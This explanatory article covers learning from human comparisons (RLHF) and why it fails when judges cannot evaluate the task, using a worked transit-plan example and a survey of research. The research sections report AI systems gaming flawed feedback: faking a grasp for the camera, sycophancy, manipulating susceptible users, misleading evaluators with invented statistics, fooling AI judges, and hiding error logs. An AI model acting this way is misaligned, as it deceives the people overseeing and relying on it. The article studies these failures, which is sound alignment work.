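# Learning from human comparisons when people can neither specify nor evaluate the task

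## Tasks that people can neither specify nor judge

Learning from human comparisons is a way to train an AI system when nobody can write its goal as a program. People look at two of the system's outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score outputs, and the system then trains to produce outputs that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They developed it on simulated robots and video games, and AI companies now apply it to the language models behind chat assistants.

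The procedure works only if people can tell which output is better. They can do this for a robot's somersault, but when comparing two plans for a city's transit system, they may confidently pick the worse one. Researchers disagree about how to train AI systems on such tasks, and some doubt that human approval should guide the training at all.

### Where a training signal comes from

A training signal indicates how well a learning system is doing. In supervised learning, it consists of correct labels. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, it is a number called the reward. The mathematics of machine learning mostly takes this signal as given, but somebody has to supply it, as OpenAI pointed out in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018).

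*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by who or what can supply the training signal. For some tasks an algorithm can supply it, since a few lines of code can count the score in a game of Go or check that a list of numbers is in order. Most useful tasks have no such code, so a human has to supply the signal, either by doing the task (labelling a picture, steering a robot by remote control) or by judging the system's attempt. The paper's example is driving "well". No formula covers everything a passenger means by the word, but a passenger can recognise a bad driver within minutes.

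That leaves tasks for which neither an algorithm nor a human can provide the training signal. The paper's examples are designing a transit system, economic policy, and the security of a large computer network. It calls some of these tasks "beyond human scale" because one person can neither perform them nor absorb enough of the relevant information to judge someone else's performance. According to the 2018 paper, there was no general method for such problems. It proposes one, iterated amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the help of copies of the model itself.

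### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF in its present form goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train systems on tasks where people recognise good behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. Asking a person to reward every action was out of the question, since reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience. So they put a reward model between the person and the learner, and ran three processes side by side:

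1. The agent, meaning the system in training, acts in its environment and adjusts itself to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
2. Software picks pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which clip is better.
3. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit all the comparisons collected so far, and the agent trains against the new scores.

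The person could also call the two clips equal, which counted half for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because people compared clips far more consistently than they scored them. On the robotics tasks, a reward model also learned much better from comparisons than from exact scores.

To turn choices into scores, the method uses a statistical formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the reward model's total score for clip A. Then

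P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, which is the predicted probability that a person chooses A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the predicted chance that one beats the other.

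Fitting the reward model uses the formula in reverse, to find the scores that best fit people's choices across hundreds of pairs. The penalty for each recorded choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. If they picked B, training raises r(B) and lowers r(A).

Christiano and colleagues corrected for human error by assuming that one answer in ten is random, however obvious the choice. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps any prediction from rising above 0.95. The correction accounts for a judge who makes occasional mistakes, but the formula has no term for one who consistently prefers the worse clip.

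In their experiments the judges were mostly good enough. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human choices were at least half as efficient as error-free choices that a program derived from that reward. In the racing game Enduro, agents learned better from people than from the game's own score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, while a beginner who never overtakes scores nothing. But in the arcade game Q*bert, agents trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

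### The backflip

The best-known result of the 2017 work is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. OpenAI called the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify" (*Learning from human preferences*, 2017). A person compared about 900 pairs of clips in under an hour, while the agent practiced for about 70 simulated hours. By the end, Hopper could flip, land upright and flip again.

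For contrast, the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. Their formula multiplies the robot's backward roll by a factor built from its height, motor effort and backward slide, each with a hand-chosen weight. It produces a less elegant backflip. The formula has no term for elegance or for the landing, both of which a viewer can see at a glance.

There is little to measure in a result like this. The researchers supplied the comparisons themselves, and the evidence of success is a video. But the video is convincing, and the method worked, because anyone can see whether a robot has done a backflip. *Preference Transformer* (2023) later described the same robot, Hopper, learning double backflips from 300 comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment in isolation failed at this, because counting rotations takes memory, but one that took the preceding moments into account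 succeeded. The difficulty was in the reward model, and the human judges had no more trouble with two rotations than with one.

Chat assistants posed a similar problem, because "helpful" is no easier to define than driving "well". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic's researchers collected new human comparisons and updated both the reward model and the assistant about once a week.

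### Why some outcomes escape judgement

OpenAI's 2017 post already acknowledged that the method is limited because it performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists reasons why that intuition may fail. The subject may be extremely technical, like raw machine code, or highly complex, like a corporate network. It may involve too many separate quantities to survey, like the internal activity of a neural network. Its effects may be delayed, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem, or it may just be unfamiliar.

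A transit plan poses several of these problems at once, starting with its size. In an appendix to the 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues listed the questions a person would have to settle to say which of two plans is better. These questions include which routes and groups of riders each plan serves badly, how much traffic it can carry through its bottlenecks, how often it will break down, how construction will affect the surrounding streets, what comparable projects cost, and at what interest rate the city can borrow. Some are not questions of fact, such as how much a saving today is worth against a cost in thirty years. A person who picks a plan by looking at two maps has answered all of them implicitly, and probably badly.

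Even specialists with good tools have trouble judging whether a chip design will work. Engineers check a processor by simulating it and using software to prove that parts of it behave correctly. Yet in Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), an industry survey with 604 participants, only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. According to the survey's executive summary, checking takes up roughly half of project time, and the risk increasingly comes from interactions between hardware, software, power and security, in addition to isolated mistakes in one part.

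The 5% reflects more than how well engineers can judge a design. Most projects in the survey were behind schedule, and a team in a hurry may knowingly send a chip to the factory before it has finished checking the design. The sample also leans towards processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who presented the results, warned against any single explanation. Even so, a person shown two processor designs side by side probably could not say which one will work.

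A judge can also reject something excellent because it is unfamiliar. Leike and colleagues cite Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. No human would have recommended the move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. If AlphaGo had been learning from people's comparisons of single moves, those people would presumably have rated this one poorly. The move's strangeness did no harm in Go, where the rules decide who has won, but no such rules would show whether an equally strange transit plan was good.

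### Waiting for the outcome

Instead of asking people to judge a plan, a city could build the system and see how well it works. Christiano and colleagues considered this in the 2018 paper and put the delay for each new data point at ten years. Training Hopper took about 900 comparisons. The city would also build only one of the two plans being compared, so even after ten years it wouldn't know how well the other would have worked.

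Old records are of limited help. In one of the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the goal, and the agents began to behave in ways it had not learned to score properly. In the video game Pong, some of them learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. A model fitted to the transit systems that cities have already built would probably have the same weakness with designs unlike any of them, and the reason for using AI is to find such designs.

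The usual workaround is to use a proxy, a quantity that people can measure soon and that tends to correlate with what they want. For transit, the proxy might be rider satisfaction in the first month. Training hard on a proxy causes other problems.

### Hard to specify, hard to understand, hard to judge

Several kinds of difficulty are easy to confuse here. The backflip is hard to specify but easy to judge, so comparisons handle it well. Other tasks have results that nobody understands but anyone with the right instrument can test. In work published in December 2024, engineers at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras used deep learning to design wireless chips. The software took hours to produce designs that would take people weeks, according to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, and the designs had random-looking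 shapes that a human would have been unlikely to draw. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," the lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta, said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. The team had a handful of the chips made, and they worked, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips*.

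Nobody had to understand those shapes to train the system that drew them. Engineers can specify in numbers what a filter or an antenna should do to a signal, and they can measure the result in a laboratory. A complete processor is harder to judge because no set of tests covers everything its users will run on it, but engineers can still have the chip made and see whether it runs. For the transit system, the goal is hard to write down, the plan is too big to take in, and no test short of building it can show whether it is good.

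In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call this last kind "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which they define as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". The word "fuzzy" comes from Leike's November 2024 essay "Crisp and fuzzy tasks", in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, experts can verify success and reliably agree on the right answer. On a fuzzy task, they may reasonably differ, and the criteria are hard to state. Fuzziness alone is not much of a problem. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, because nobody can spell out what makes something look like a bus, yet people are excellent at it.

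The problem lies in the second half of the definition, especially the word "systematically". More judges or more comparisons would average out random errors, but they can't average out errors that all lean the same way. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Physicists widely accepted it for much of the nineteenth century, though the evidence for it was lacking, and polling more of them would have produced more agreement. They changed their minds only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Nobody came to harm from the wrong theory of light in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research into whether advanced AI systems are safe, where the equivalent experiment would be to release a dangerous system and see what it does.

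## What comparisons teach when the judges are wrong

If people choose plans by how good they look, the reward model learns how good plans look, and no one can tell from the comparisons that this differs from how good the plans are.

### Three transit plans

Suppose a city is choosing between buses, a tram and a monorail. The bus network is the best plan, but the judges underrate it because its benefits are spread over hundreds of routes. The monorail looks impressive, but it would break down often and wouldn't serve most riders.

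| Plan | True value | Value as it looks to the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Buses | 10 | 6 |
| Tram | 7 | 8 |
| Monorail | 2 | 9 |

The judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but they depend on how good each option looks to the judges, shown in the right-hand column. The tram looks 2 points better than the buses, so the judges prefer it with probability 0.88. They prefer the monorail to the tram with probability 0.73 and to the buses with probability 0.95. Judges who could see the true values would pick the buses over the monorail more than 999 times in 1,000.

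From these choices, the reward model learns that the monorail beats the tram by 1 point and the tram beats the buses by 2. This order is exactly backwards, and more data would make the estimates more precise without correcting it. A hundred comparisons of the monorail and the tram would put the monorail's share of the votes at 73%, give or take about nine percentage points, and ten thousand would shrink that margin to less than one percentage point. The model would also pass the obvious test of predicting new choices by the same judges.

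### Random errors and shared errors

Now suppose the judges see the true values, but a software fault flips 30% of their answers at random. If the judges prefer one plan with probability p, the recorded probability is 0.3 + 0.4p. The preference for buses over the tram falls from 0.95 to 0.68, and the preferences for the tram and for buses over the monorail both fall to about 0.70. All three stay above one half, so the reward model still puts the plans in the right order, and a hundred comparisons of each pair would almost certainly be enough to find that order. The order would disappear only if the fault flipped half the answers.

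The faulty data does distort the scores. The true gaps between neighbouring plans are 3 and 5 points, but a reward model fitted to that data would put them at roughly 0.5 and 0.6.

Experiments with language models mostly support this tolerance for random error. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reward models kept performing about as well until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 80% on a standard benchmark when trained with a quarter of its labels random. It scored 76% with half the labels random and 53%, close to chance, with all of them random.

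Accuracy of this kind depends only on which of two outputs scores higher, so it can miss a shrinking gap between their scores. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), flipping 16% of labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers for a small reward model, and flipping 33% halved it for a larger one, while accuracy hardly changed. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to judge nearly destroyed the signal, but flipping the easiest 30% left it largely intact.

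Human mistakes probably cluster on the hard pairs. Wu asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. This suggests that they had little reason for many of their original choices, but it does not show that those choices were wrong, because they could no longer see the two answers side by side.

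*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) most clearly separates scattered errors from shared ones. Yue and Vance trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with an automatic grader accepting or rejecting each answer. One grader accepted 35% of wrong answers, chosen by an arbitrary rule. On the training questions, the model learned which wrong answers would be accepted, and the grader accepted more than 80% of the wrong answers it gave. On new questions, the grader accepted 35–36%, no better than chance, because the model had memorised individual grader mistakes that didn't help it there.

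An AI judge with a consistent bias against one kind of answer did far more harm. It rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, among 750 training questions. On new questions, the trained model refused to name 98% of the capitals of this kind that it had known before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten them. A majority vote of five AI judges did almost as much damage, because the judges shared the bias.

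### Why optimisation makes the errors worse

A mistaken reward model does no harm until a system trains against it. Training searches for outputs with high scores, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the judges overrate it.

In OpenAI's 2017 experiments with human comparisons, a robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts on video. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. They could do this because they had noticed the trick and knew what a real grasp looks like. Nobody knows what similar aid would help people judge a transit plan.

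In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the output's score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a system starts out proposing each of the three transit plans a third of the time. The average apparent value is 7.7 and the average true value is 6.3. At β = 1 the system proposes the monorail 71% of the time, which raises the average apparent value to 8.6 but lowers the average true value to 3.6. At β = 3 it proposes the monorail 95% of the time and the average true value falls to 2.2, but someone watching the reward would see further improvement, because the average apparent value rises to 9.0.

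That example is extreme because the judges have the order entirely backwards. Usually, apparent value and true value are somewhat correlated. Suppose that, across thousands of plans, apparent value is true value plus an independent error, and that true value and error follow bell curves of the same width. The plan that looks best will then usually be better than average, but on average half of its apparent lead will be error. Searching through more plans increases both the lead and the error. If the errors are occasionally enormous, as they might be for designs unlike anything the judges have seen, almost the whole lead can be error.

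In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the same idealised model to study sycophancy, the tendency of chat assistants to agree with a user's false belief. They proved that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(βr) among the original model's answers. To see how often this happens, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and used public reward models to score 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

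They then generated several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies produced more sycophancy on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less on the others. Optimisation therefore amplifies whatever bias the reward already has, whether towards flattery or away from it.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from a released product, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A user told the model that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and it replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

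A model can learn to manipulate people even if only a few of its judges are at fault. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, as few as 2% of whom could be manipulated. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else, so the manipulation would barely show up in an average over all users.

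### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, September 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches language models to fool real people without anyone intending it. The researchers used tasks with known answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

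For the reading task, the researchers trained two versions of the model. One used a reward model built from human judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other used a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated one by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests.

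The 35 reading evaluators, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question. The programming evaluators were ten students experienced in Python, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, they judged the models' work on 250 questions, without knowing whether it was produced before or after RLHF.

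| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved (false positives) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the reading evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so neither group had become lazy.

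RLHF changed the models' wrong answers. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently and cited invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. The programs became more tangled, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. One faulty program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

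As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead and had people judge answers to 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased far less than before. This suggests that the models learned to mislead from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

Later work casts doubt on the reading result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward model never saw the passage. Since neither model could tell which answer was right, training could teach little except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model that could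 read them, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique. They argued that RLHF software commonly cuts long texts, and said they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because people short of time cannot check long documents either. This describes many judges fairly, but it does not explain why the model in training should also lack the passage. An expert system designing a transit network would presumably have read the plans.

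The programming result is more credible. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the human study for either task.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) avoids the problem of missing text, though its judges are AI models. It trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, and the judge saw the whole problem and solution but not the correct answer. With one of the weakest judges, approval of the smaller model's work rose from 62% to 100% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With the strongest judge, approval of the larger model's work rose from 66% to 78% while its accuracy stayed at 61%. One solution this judge accepted set out every step correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

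Wang also ran a control that rewarded correct answers. The larger model gained about five points, so the judges were the reason it failed to improve when they supplied the reward. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even in the control, so only its drops in accuracy are evidence against the judges. Better judges were harder to fool, and both models are tiny by current standards.

In one test in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model rewarded only for how far it shifted a stubborn listener's beliefs went from making about one fabricated claim per game to more than six.

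### Judges who see only part of what happened

Judges who reason correctly can still be wrong if they see too little. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF teaches a system in that case. The judge sees only a trace of the system's work, such as a log file, infers what probably happened, and prefers the trace that suggests the better outcome. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF trains the system to leave traces that look good to this judge.

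In one example, an AI assistant is asked to install software on a user's computer. It can attempt the installation openly, so that any errors appear in the log, add a command that discards error messages, or skip the installation. If the log is blank, the judge cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the job or hid a failure.

For example, suppose a successful installation is worth 6, skipping it 0, an open failure −4, and a hidden failure −5, because the user does not know that anything needs repair. If half of all attempts succeed, attempting openly is worth 1 on average, and attempting with errors hidden is worth 0.5. But suppose the judge sees a blank log and thinks there is a 20% chance that it hides a failure and an 80% chance that the installation was skipped. The judge then values the blank log at −1, compared with −4 for an error message. Attempting with errors hidden now appears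 to be worth 2.5 on average, so the assistant learns to hide errors. The judge would have to be more than 80% sure that a blank log hid a failure before attempting openly scored higher.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The system looks better than it would if it behaved well, because it makes the judge overestimate it more. "Deceptive" refers to the judge's false belief, and the system need not intend to deceive.

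The opposite failure is overjustification, where the system gives up too much of what the user wants in order to look good. In Lang and colleagues' second example, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log unless the assistant turns on detailed reporting, which produces pages of text the user does not want. A suspicious judge takes an empty log to mean that the assistant skipped the job, so the assistant learns to turn on the reporting. They compare this to a doctoral student in a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser. The student could report on last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it, so the two never discuss what to do next.

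They prove that whenever RLHF prefers a worse policy (a way of behaving) to the best one, at least one of these failures must be present. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees, and its core is a piece of bookkeeping:

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

The policy that RLHF prefers has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. The judge must therefore overestimate this policy more than the best policy, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is called overjustification.

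The theorem is general, but the accompanying experiments use only the two installation examples and a simulated judge. In these experiments, the assistant's behaviour changed almost exactly where the theory predicted. Knowing the judge's beliefs would let designers correct some of the resulting errors, but not all, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Comparing logs therefore cannot reveal how the user feels about that difference.

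### What error-free rankings leave out

A comparison records which output is better but not by how much, so even a judge who sees everything and makes no mistakes leaves out information. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) used an analogy with elections to show how harmful this omission can be.

Here is a version of their example with numbers filled in. A model has three ways of answering questions, and it must use the same one for three questions because it cannot tell them apart. The quick way is worth 10, 10 and 0 on the three questions, the eccentric way 0, 0 and 10, and the careful way 9, 9 and 8. The careful way is best overall, with a total of 26 against 20 for the quick way and 10 for the eccentric way, but it comes second on every question. When every comparison is correct, the quick way beats the careful way on two questions out of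 three, and RLHF picks the quick way.

Zhao and colleagues prove that no method based only on rankings avoids this, even with unlimited comparisons. For any starting model, there is some goal on which the trained model falls short of the best attainable result by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies the model can choose from. This is a worst case, and the theorem does not show how often real tasks come close to it.

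They do offer one realistic candidate. Models that are good at reasoning often stop to recheck or undo a step, though this is usually unnecessary. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, in place of a human judge, compare pairs of correct answers to 50 questions, one with such backtracking and one without. It preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. Each choice is reasonable, since the direct answer is correct and shorter, but training on these choices would remove a habit that keeps the model from failing on harder problems.

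*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that a lopsided vote between two answers doesn't show how strongly people prefer the winner. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry formula used in RLHF turns the proportion of votes into a gap in score, so it gives both improvements the same weight. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which leaves no proportion to measure. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses a related measure for users who want different things. It divides the average benefit users could have had, if training had access to their true preferences, by the average benefit they actually get.

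Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to have the better answer instead of the worse one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. The test favoured the first model, which was trained on the same kind of data it was tested on, and the payments were hypothetical. Still, the labelling took only about 6–10% longer.

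A few numerical scores may help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory in which the number of scores needed to keep the loss within a constant factor grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. But the scores still have to be right, and the judges in the transit example would wrongly give the monorail a 9.

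## Keeping comparisons and correcting for the judge's errors

Biased comparisons still contain information. The judges in the transit example rate the buses 4 points too low, the tram 1 point too high and the monorail 7 points too high. Anyone who knew these errors could subtract them from the reward model's scores and recover the true order without new comparisons. Some researchers therefore want to keep human comparisons and correct for the errors in them, either by interpreting the choices differently or by changing what they ask people and when.

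### Modelling how the judge errs

The most direct correction puts the judge's errors into the formula. The 2017 method did this for random errors by assuming that one answer in ten was random. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, went further and gave each judge a trust value, α, which multiplies the gap in score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(r(A) − r(B))))

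At α = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. At α = 0 the judge answers at random, and the answers have no effect on training. At α = −1 the judge reliably prefers the worse option, so the answers are as informative as a good judge's once they are reversed. The method learns the trust values and the reward model together, and the judges do not have to compare the same pairs. In synthetic tests where reliable judges outnumbered adversarial ones, it learned a reward with the correct sign about 99% of the time.

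The method needs most judges to be reliable. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a good reward with mostly honest judges fits the data exactly as well as a bad reward with mostly hostile ones. The method chooses between them by assuming that most judges are reliable. In the transit example, most judges make the same mistake, so the method would distrust a lone expert who voted for the buses and might even reverse that expert's votes.

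Errors are easier to model when someone knows the right answers. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues showed that whether the learned reward will favour agreement is determined by a single statistic, which measures how judges choose between replies that agree with the user and replies that don't. Researchers can collect these choices using questions where the user is plainly wrong. With transit plans, nobody knows the right answers without an independent audit of the finished system.

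### Why choices alone cannot separate values from errors

Without an answer key, the judges' values and their errors both have to come from the same choices. Here are three explanations of the votes in the transit example:

| What the judges want (buses, tram, monorail) | How they err |
|---|---|
| 10, 7, 2 | They underrate the buses by 4 and overrate the tram by 1 and the monorail by 7 |
| 6, 8, 9 | They make no systematic errors |
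| −6, −8, −9 | They reliably prefer whatever they want less |

All three rows predict exactly the same votes, so more votes would not help to choose between them. But a city would build the bus network if it believed the top row and the monorail if it believed the middle row.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It describes a person by a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof is trivial, because one such planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. So even someone who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not rule out any reward. Caution doesn't solve the problem either,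 because whatever an AI system does, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual response to a problem like this, does not reliably pick out a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and found that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. In a third, the person wants the opposite and fails at every step. Each takes little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A believable explanation needs a longer program because it also has to state how strong each bias is, for instance how much more an irrelevant number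 affects what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. Flipping the sign of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, and the claim that believable explanations are longer is a plausible conjecture. A poker example shows that the problem can arise in practice. Alice has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the cards. An observer could learn more by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but inferring her motives from that also requires assumptions about how people behave.

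People make such assumptions all the time, and often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that an AI system would need some of these too. Their result therefore doesn't rule out modelling a judge's errors, as long as part of the error model comes from a source other than the judge's choices.

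Christiano made a similar argument about what he called the "easy goal inference problem". In this problem, a system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must work out, at least roughly, what the person wants. He considered even this problem wide open. Better predictions don't solve it, because a perfect model of a person can only imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better, a system has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so the error model is "the main affair". Simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains. Christiano thought the approach could work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

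Experimenting on the judge can sometimes provide the missing evidence. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) modelled a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns which ones work, while an AI system sees only the choices. Suppose two options succeed 20% and 60% of the time, and the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. The options then seem to the user to succeed 60% and 80% of the time, so the user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options do succeed that often. They proved that an observer who cannot see the outcomes can do no better than guess which kind of user this is.

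Confirmation bias is different, because the user discounts failures more heavily the more they already trust the option. The observer can test for it by forcing a run of failures. After a finite number, which can be calculated in advance, an unbiased user gives up on the option while a biased one sticks with it. But the test doesn't detect every bias, since a user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure would respond to the forced failures just as an unbiased user would. The test also requires sabotaging something the user has chosen, and a city could hardly do that to a tram line.

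### Modelling what the judge believes

Some judges want the right thing and choose sensibly, but are wrong about what the AI system did. In the robot-hand experiment, people approved what they mistook for a real grasp. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, proposed crediting the behaviour the judge believed had occurred. If the designers know that the judge thought they saw a grasp, they can treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good and reward real grasps.

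Their method describes each output by its features, and records both how strongly each feature is present and how strongly the judge believes it is present. The judge cares about each feature to a certain degree, its weight. Then:

- judge's score = sum of (weight × believed strength)
- true value = sum of (weight × actual strength)

The weights are the same in both lines. If the designers know the judge's beliefs, they can work out the weights from the scores and then apply them to what actually happened.

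One of their examples is a child who scores four stories. Suppose that only four features matter: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The scores give four equations:

- rule-breaking + moral lessons = −3
- non-linear storytelling + moral lessons = 1
- scariness + moral lessons = 0
- 3 × non-linear storytelling + 2 × moral lessons = 4

Subtracting the fourth equation from three times the second shows that the weight on moral lessons is −1. The other weights are then −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling and 1 for scariness. Four scores are enough to predict what the child will think of any other story with these features.

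Learning what the judge values is harder when the judge misses something. Suppose a person scores pieces of code and doesn't notice that one has a security hole. If no other example has a hole, we can't tell from the scores how much the person minds security holes, and even a reward that favours them fits the data. Adding one piece of code whose hole the person does notice fixes this, even though they still misread the other one. In general, the weights can always be recovered if the features of every possible output can be produced by adding and subtracting the judge's beliefs about the examples. The judge can be wrong about many outputs, but has to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time.

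This requirement is much weaker than needing a judge who is always right, but it may still not hold for a transit plan. If the benefits of a bus network are so scattered that nobody notices them in any plan, no model of the judges' beliefs can recover how much people value those benefits.

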